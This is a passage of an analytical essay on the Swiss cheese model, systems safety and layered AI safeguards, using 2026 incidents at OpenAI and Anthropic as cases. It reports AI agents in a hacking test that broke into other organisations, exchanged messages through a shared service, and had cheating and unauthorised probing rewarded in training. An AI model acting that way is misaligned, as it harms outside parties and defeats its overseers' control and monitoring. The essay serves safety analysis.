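The table lists the layers in both cases. Neither company sorted its protections this way, so the table and the conclusions drawn from it are an interpretation of the companies' reports.

| Layer | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers used on public products | Off on purpose | Off on purpose |
| Isolation from the internet | Present, but undermined by a shared service | Missing because of a misconfiguration |
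| Separation of agents | Undermined by the same service | Not put to the test, as each agent worked alone |
| Instructions about limits | Weaker than on public products | No list of forbidden targets, and a false statement about internet access |
| Training to behave as intended | Fell short | Fell short |
| Monitoring | Raised alarms that did not stop the tests in time | Mostly checks of a sample afterwards |
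| Detection by the organisations attacked | Hugging Face noticed | Nobody noticed in the first three incidents |

The Swiss cheese model explains much of what happened. Both companies depended heavily on isolation because they had removed other layers, and both ran tests that could turn a missing layer into an accident. OpenAI's test also had what Reason would have called a latent condition. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test, and some of those were probably impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Whoever wrote a faulty task was presumably not thinking about break-ins at other companies, but an agent that couldn't solve a task honestly had more reason to look for another way.

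The Swiss cheese model is less useful for explaining why so many layers were missing at once. A hole is a weakness in a slice, but both companies had sensibly removed whole slices to find out how dangerous their AI models were. One decision can remove several layers that would otherwise have failed independently. A company planning such a test needs to ask what the remaining layers can do alone. The systems view of accidents deals with how a company comes to make such decisions and why warnings get lost between teams.

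The drawing also can't show a danger that learns from the holes. OpenAI had trained its research model while agents could exchange messages and reach the internet through the faulty service. The company's later review found that some kinds of cheating and unauthorised probing had increased during training because they sometimes earned a reward. Closing the original hole in July didn't undo the model's practice at looking for holes, and on 8 July agents found a new way to communicate. OpenAI eventually stopped using the research model and others derived from it, and locked away the weights.

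## Did safety science's criticisms of the model come with it?

Some of the criticisms came with the model. AI writers who know safety science repeat the main ones, sometimes only a few pages after recommending the model. But the best-known AI drawings leave out latent conditions, the weaknesses that management decisions create long before an accident, so they can't show how one decision, such as bringing a launch forward, weakens several safeguards at once.

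### What the critics object to

Reason's drawing is linear. An arrow passes through one slice after another until it reaches the harm, whereas real accidents have many causes that often act on one another. The drawing is also static. *Hot cheese*, which proposes a replacement, lists simplicity and a "static portrait of complex systems" among the criticisms of Reason's model, but adds that more and more people use the model because the metaphor is memorable. The criticism that it is static applies more to the drawing than to Reason's article, in which he wrote that the holes open, close and move.

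Another complaint is that the model doesn't define the holes or explain why they line up. Reason reviewed the model with Erik Hollnagel and Jean Pariès in 2006 for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Writing about AI has the same problem, since a hole can be anything from an unsolved research question to a request that a filter doesn't recognise.

The model is also easiest to apply after an accident. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) calls it one of the most practical and widely applied frameworks for investigators. They already know what harm occurred and can work back to the defences that failed. A company about to release a chatbot knows which defences it has but has to guess where they will fail. The 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic fit into a table of layers partly because investigators had already worked out which layers failed.

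Larouzee and Le Coze defend the model, largely by drawing on its history. The diagram that Reason and Wreathall sketched in 1987 had five elements: senior decision-makers, the managers below them, the conditions for work (such as training and equipment), the work itself, and the defences. It showed how decisions about training or maintenance gradually affect the people doing the work, and sometimes the defences too. Reason simplified it in 2000 because his medical readers knew less about human factors than people in aviation or nuclear power did.

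Before he proposed the Swiss cheese model, Reason compared latent conditions to pathogens that live in a body without making it ill. He suggested that the more senior a person is, the more of these pathogens they can create. He also thought an organisation could find latent conditions before an accident by watching a few indicators, much as a doctor checks heart rate and blood pressure. So he meant his ideas to help prevent accidents as well as investigate them.

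Larouzee and Le Coze conclude that the model is still relevant because of these "systemic foundations" and its long use in high-risk industries. They also suggest that some critics had professional and commercial motives, such as seeking research funding or consulting work, which may be true but doesn't make the criticisms wrong. The historical defence is also of limited help to AI writers. Most of them borrowed the simplified drawing of 2000 rather than the earlier diagrams, so criticisms that are unfair to Reason may still apply to them.

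### The systems view, and a car that didn't brake

The main alternative comes from Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who tested with John Knight whether 27 programs failed independently. In her systems view, accidents happen when an organisation and its technology together fail to keep operations within safe limits. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven of her lessons to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Reliable parts, for example, can still interact dangerously.

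One of Dobbe's examples is a crash in Florida in May 2016. A Tesla Model S was driving on Autopilot when a lorry crossed the highway in front of it. The car didn't brake, and its driver died. Tesla said that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the lorry's white side against a brightly lit sky.

Tesla's explanation fits the Swiss cheese model as two slices with a hole in the same place. The US National Transportation Safety Board went further. It acknowledged that both drivers had made mistakes, but also found that the car's design let its driver stop paying attention for long periods and use Autopilot in ways Tesla had warned against. Tesla had also not designed the system to recognise a lorry crossing the road.

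The two slices were therefore connected. A driver who has watched Autopilot work well for hours has less reason to keep watching the road, so the first slice can weaken the second even when it works. Making Autopilot a little more reliable might make this worse, because the driver would trust it more.

Dobbe's remedy is to set constraints, which are conditions the whole system must always satisfy, and to decide who enforces each one. For Autopilot, one constraint would be that the driver can't stop paying attention for long. Another would be that the car either detects a crossing lorry or doesn't drive itself on roads where missing one could be fatal. Some constraints belong in the car's design, while others may need rules from a regulator.

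Dobbe writes that whoever enforces a constraint needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and an accurate model of the process. *Engineering a Safer World*, a forum post that shares its title with Leveson's book, gives a similar list for preventing people from losing control of an AI. OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity to a hacking test in June 2026 but let it continue. They seem to have had the first three things but lacked an accurate model, since they misjudged what the agents were doing.

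The systems view also has drawbacks. An analyst has to study the company, its regulators and its customers as well as the product, and may still not get a number that can be compared between companies. Leveson thinks risk may be better expressed in ways other than probabilities, and Dobbe wants AI developers to combine learning with firm guarantees. But he admits that building constraints into a trained model is "notoriously hard", and he knew of no method that worked at scale. Until such a method exists, a developer still needs to measure how many harmful requests get past the filters.

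### Two methods for finding hazards

AI researchers have drawn on safety science for years. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) combines theories of accidents and organisations into a framework for assessing AI systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes safety engineering methods that people have considered for AI. Two of them roughly match the two sides of this debate.

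In the first, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst goes through a system part by part. For each way a part could fail, the analyst estimates how severe the failure would be, how likely it is and how easy it would be to detect, then combines the estimates into a priority score. The second, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), comes from Leveson's approach. The analyst maps who or what controls each part of the system, including people, and looks for control actions that could be unsafe.

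Suppose a company uses a classifier to block harmful requests. An analyst using FMEA would ask how the classifier could miss one. An analyst using STPA would also ask who sets its threshold and what they know when they set it. If a product manager receives hundreds of complaints about blocked homework questions but hardly ever hears about a harmful request that got through, each complaint is a reason to loosen the threshold a little. After a year the classifier may miss far more harmful requests than it did at launch, although nobody decided to accept that risk.

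In a 2023 paper, Rismani and colleagues applied safety-engineering frameworks to the development of text-to-image models. A diagram from that paper, used in Hendrycks's 2024 textbook, shows feedback loops in AI development, for example in how developers choose training data. The Swiss cheese model cannot show such loops because its arrow only goes forward through the slices.

### Recommending the model and criticising it

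Dan Hendrycks helped bring the drawing into machine learning, and he also did much to bring in the criticism. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) recommend defence in depth as one of several principles that safety-critical industries share. But they warn that older methods of analysis look for a "root cause" that sets off a chain of events, and capture only linear causes. They write that in complex systems it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed.

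Their factors include safety culture, the cost of safety features, the resources of safety teams, and pressure from deadlines and competitors. They list these for a practical reason. If researchers had to show that their work directly prevents a particular disaster, nobody could justify work such as improving inspection tools, which might slightly reduce many risks.

Defence in depth is advice about design, so a designer can follow it and still reject linear accounts of accidents in favour of more tangled causes. The Swiss cheese drawing causes difficulty when somebody uses it to work out how much safer the layers make a system.

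That happens in the textbook. Hendrycks, in *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, presents the Swiss cheese model with examples from infectious disease and AI. He measures reliability in "nines": a system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and so on. For a success probability p, the number of nines is:

k = −log₁₀(1 − p)

Hendrycks thinks it is often reasonable to assume that another layer removes about 90% of the remaining risk. On this assumption, each layer adds a nine to the percentage of risk removed, so three layers would remove about 99.9%.

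The assumption is worded correctly for calculating joint failure, because it concerns the risk that remains after the earlier layers. But the examples give each layer's rate in isolation. Training makes a model reject 90% of harmful requests, an "artificial conscience" fails one time in ten, and a monitor catches nine out of ten cases of bad behaviour. Together these give 99.9% protection only if each layer works as well on what the others miss as it does in general.

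In Yang's tests, fixed rules backing up a language model came close to that, but a second language model fell well short. The three overlapping layers in the earlier example together missed 4% of harmful requests, which is about 1.4 nines instead of three.

Hendrycks's three layers also address different dangers. The training deals with harmful requests from users, whereas the conscience is meant to stop the AI from causing harm in pursuit of its own objective. If the AI has no such objective and answers a dangerous question, the conscience might never be triggered.

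A few pages later, Hendrycks groups the Swiss cheese model with other models that look for failed components, and writes that safety engineers largely consider such approaches "overly simplistic and outdated". He gives three reasons.

The first criticism is that accidents can happen when every component works. In 1999, NASA's Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs for landing. Sensors in the legs registered the movement as touchdown, so the software switched off the thrusters before the spacecraft had landed, and it crashed. Each part worked as intended, but the designers had missed how the parts would interact.

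The second reason is that an effect can influence its own cause. A system that ranks advertisements by clicks also affects those clicks, because people click more on whatever is at the top. If it underestimates this effect, it may keep a poor advertisement in first place indefinitely.

Hendrycks's last reason is that background conditions may matter more than any particular event. If people keep spilling drinks at a crowded party, inviting fewer people or finding a bigger room would work better than asking last year's culprits to be more careful.

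He still finds the older models useful for identifying direct causes of failure and specific repairs. It makes sense to use both kinds of model, because a company that discovers a jailbreak should repair the classifier and also ask why its tests missed the jailbreak.

The criticism also appears in the book's teaching material. *Component Failure Accident Models and Methods*, a page on the book's website, includes a question for students about why such models are unhelpful for complex systems that involve both people and technology. Hendrycks's recommended reading on safety engineering includes Leveson and the sociologist Charles Perrow but not Reason. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly connected.

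A careful reader of the textbook would therefore learn the criticisms, but the drawing is much easier to copy than the pages that explain its limits.

### Does the model assume that failures are random?

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, published in July 2026, Joshua Kroll and three co-authors describe the Swiss cheese model as one "in which failure is assumed to be random". If they are right, the model is seriously flawed, because it would leave out the management failures that they want AI companies to address.

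The charge is wrong about Reason's views. He studied errors because they have patterns. Larouzee and Le Coze recount the error that started his interest in the early 1970s. He was making tea when his cat began howling for food, and he put a spoonful of cat food in the teapot. Reason noted that this was anything but random, since he was doing two similar things at once.

Reason's latent conditions aren't random either. If a hospital schedules appointments too tightly, every surgeon has less time for every check. The resulting holes have a common source, and a manager could predict roughly where they will appear. His suggestion that senior people can create more pathogens would make little sense if failures were just bad luck.

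The charge is more plausible, however, if "random" means that the layers fail independently, not that failures happen without a pattern. Reason denied that failures lack a pattern, but someone could agree with him and still treat the layers as independent when estimating how often all of them will fail, as *CivicShield* does. So the charge fits some later uses of the model.

*Unsafe at any AUC* is more convincing about such calculations. Kroll and his co-authors object to multiplying the failure rates of individual components, especially when the manufacturer has only asserted those rates. They add that the rates often assume good maintenance, which organisations tend to undervalue. Both problems apply to AI filters. The developer usually measures a filter's miss rate itself, and the rate can rise as attackers find new jailbreaks, unless somebody keeps retraining the filter.

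Their criticism of the AI safety field is less fair. They say that people concerned about AI safety often treat AI as too new for traditional ideas of safety to apply, citing a 2021 work by Hendrycks and colleagues as an example. But Hendrycks and Mazeika drew heavily on systems safety the following year, and the textbook has a long chapter on safety engineering. A better criticism is that AI writers know this literature but don't change their diagrams to reflect it.

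### What eight works carried over

The table shows how eight AI works treat these matters in their passages on accidents or layered protection. Not all use the Swiss cheese drawing. Dobbe, for example, works directly from Leveson.

| Work | Source of the idea | Criticism it passes on | Latent conditions, or something similar | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2021 | The caption gives none | Calls the drawing highly simplified | Boeing's rushed decisions, but outside the drawing | Calls the research problems interdependent |
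| Dobbe, 2022 | Leveson's lessons | Chains of events can't explain accidents adequately | Institutions and working conditions are part of the system | Prefers constraints to probabilities |
| Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022 | Practice in safety-critical industries | Older methods capture only linear causes | Pressure from deadlines and competitors | Warns that hazards aren't independent |
| *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, 2023 | Organisational safety | None beside the drawing | Safety culture, as one of the slices | Expects the layers to make up for each other's weaknesses |
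| Hendrycks, 2024 | Reason | Simplistic and outdated | Competition and safety costs, several pages after the drawing | Warns that layers interact, but adds a nine for each |
| Dung and Mai, 2025 | Reason | Cites Larouzee and Le Coze's review of the critics | Companies' reluctance to pay for safety | States the assumption and questions it |
| Bengio and colleagues, 2026 | Machine learning papers, among others | Current techniques have flaws | Organisational measures, as one kind of layer | Defines the layers as independent |
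| *Unsafe at any AUC*, 2026 | Earlier safety science | The model treats failure as random | Rushed work and bad incentives, as its main subject | Objects to multiplying assumed failure rates |

Nearly all of these works discuss organisations and their management, but usually not when explaining why holes line up. Hendrycks's textbook cites Reason's "The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems" (1990) for the model, but the textbook's passage on the model presents the holes simply as weaknesses in each defence and doesn't mention latent conditions.

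Some later drawings bring organisations back as slices. This is an improvement on a drawing that contains only software, but it still hides management's effect on the other slices. The textbook shows safety culture as a slice in its Swiss cheese drawing, but ten pages later Hendrycks describes it as broadly influencing the safety of the whole system, a description much closer to Reason's.

### How one decision opens several holes

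Imagine a company hears about a rival's new model and brings its own launch forward by a month. The red team now has two weeks instead of six. The people who review training data stop checking documents in languages they can't read. Staff who normally investigate alerts prepare for the launch instead, and the outside auditor gets the test results a day before the deadline. A Swiss cheese drawing of the company would look the same as before, because every slice is still there.

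The effect on the numbers can be large. Suppose three layers each miss 10% of harmful requests when staff have had time to prepare them properly, and 20% when they haven't. If the layers fail independently in both cases, the chance that a request gets past all three is:

Normal launch: 0.1³ = 0.1%

Rushed launch: 0.2³ = 0.8%

After a rushed launch, each layer lets through twice as many of the harmful requests that reach it, so all three together let through eight times as many. If the company rushes half its launches and every launch receives the same number of harmful requests, nearly nine in ten of the requests that get past all three layers will come from rushed launches. The true figure could be worse, because a shortened test might leave the same gap in every layer.

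A fourth layer would help, but the people designing it would face the same deadline. A manager who looked for the latent condition would instead ask whether the launch had to be early, or whether the company could release the model to fewer people at first.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such pressure can also distort the evidence about a safeguard. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll and his co-authors, describes how Boeing, under business pressure, suppressed many safety activities for a new subsystem. The company told regulators that the subsystem had worked well in a military tanker aircraft. But the MAX version differed in important ways, and Boeing didn't tell the pilots. An AI company could make the same mistake by relying on tests of an older classifier, or of one that protected a different model.

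Anthropic at one point produced training environments faster than it vetted them. A Swiss cheese diagram of its safeguards would still have shown vetting as a slice, but not that the vetting was expected to handle more work than before.

Competition is harder to deal with because it comes from outside the company. Hendrycks points out that when one developer lowers its standards and moves faster, others may feel they have to do the same. This pressure can weaken safeguards at several companies at the same time. It also limits what a good manager can achieve alone, since a company that delays its launch may lose customers to one that doesn't.

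Differences between the industries complicate David Robinson's suggestion that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants or busy airports. Hendrycks discusses "high reliability organisations", such as air traffic control, which have few accidents despite using dangerous technology. Critics of the idea reply that operators in these organisations understand the technology almost completely, and that their procedures have changed little in decades. Safety is also central to the business in some of these industries, because an airline with frequent crashes would lose its passengers. AI companies work with models they understand poorly and replace every few months, and their customers may not notice when a safeguard becomes weaker.

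Some safety practices should still transfer. *Unsafe at any AUC* recommends giving safety staff senior positions, rewarding employees who are habitually critical, and studying near misses as well as accidents. A company could also watch a few indicators, as Reason suggested, such as how many days each red team had compared with what it asked for, how many training environments were waiting for review, and how many alerts staff had closed without investigating. None of these would reveal a particular jailbreak, but if all three got worse in the weeks before a launch, managers would have good reason to expect new holes in several slices.
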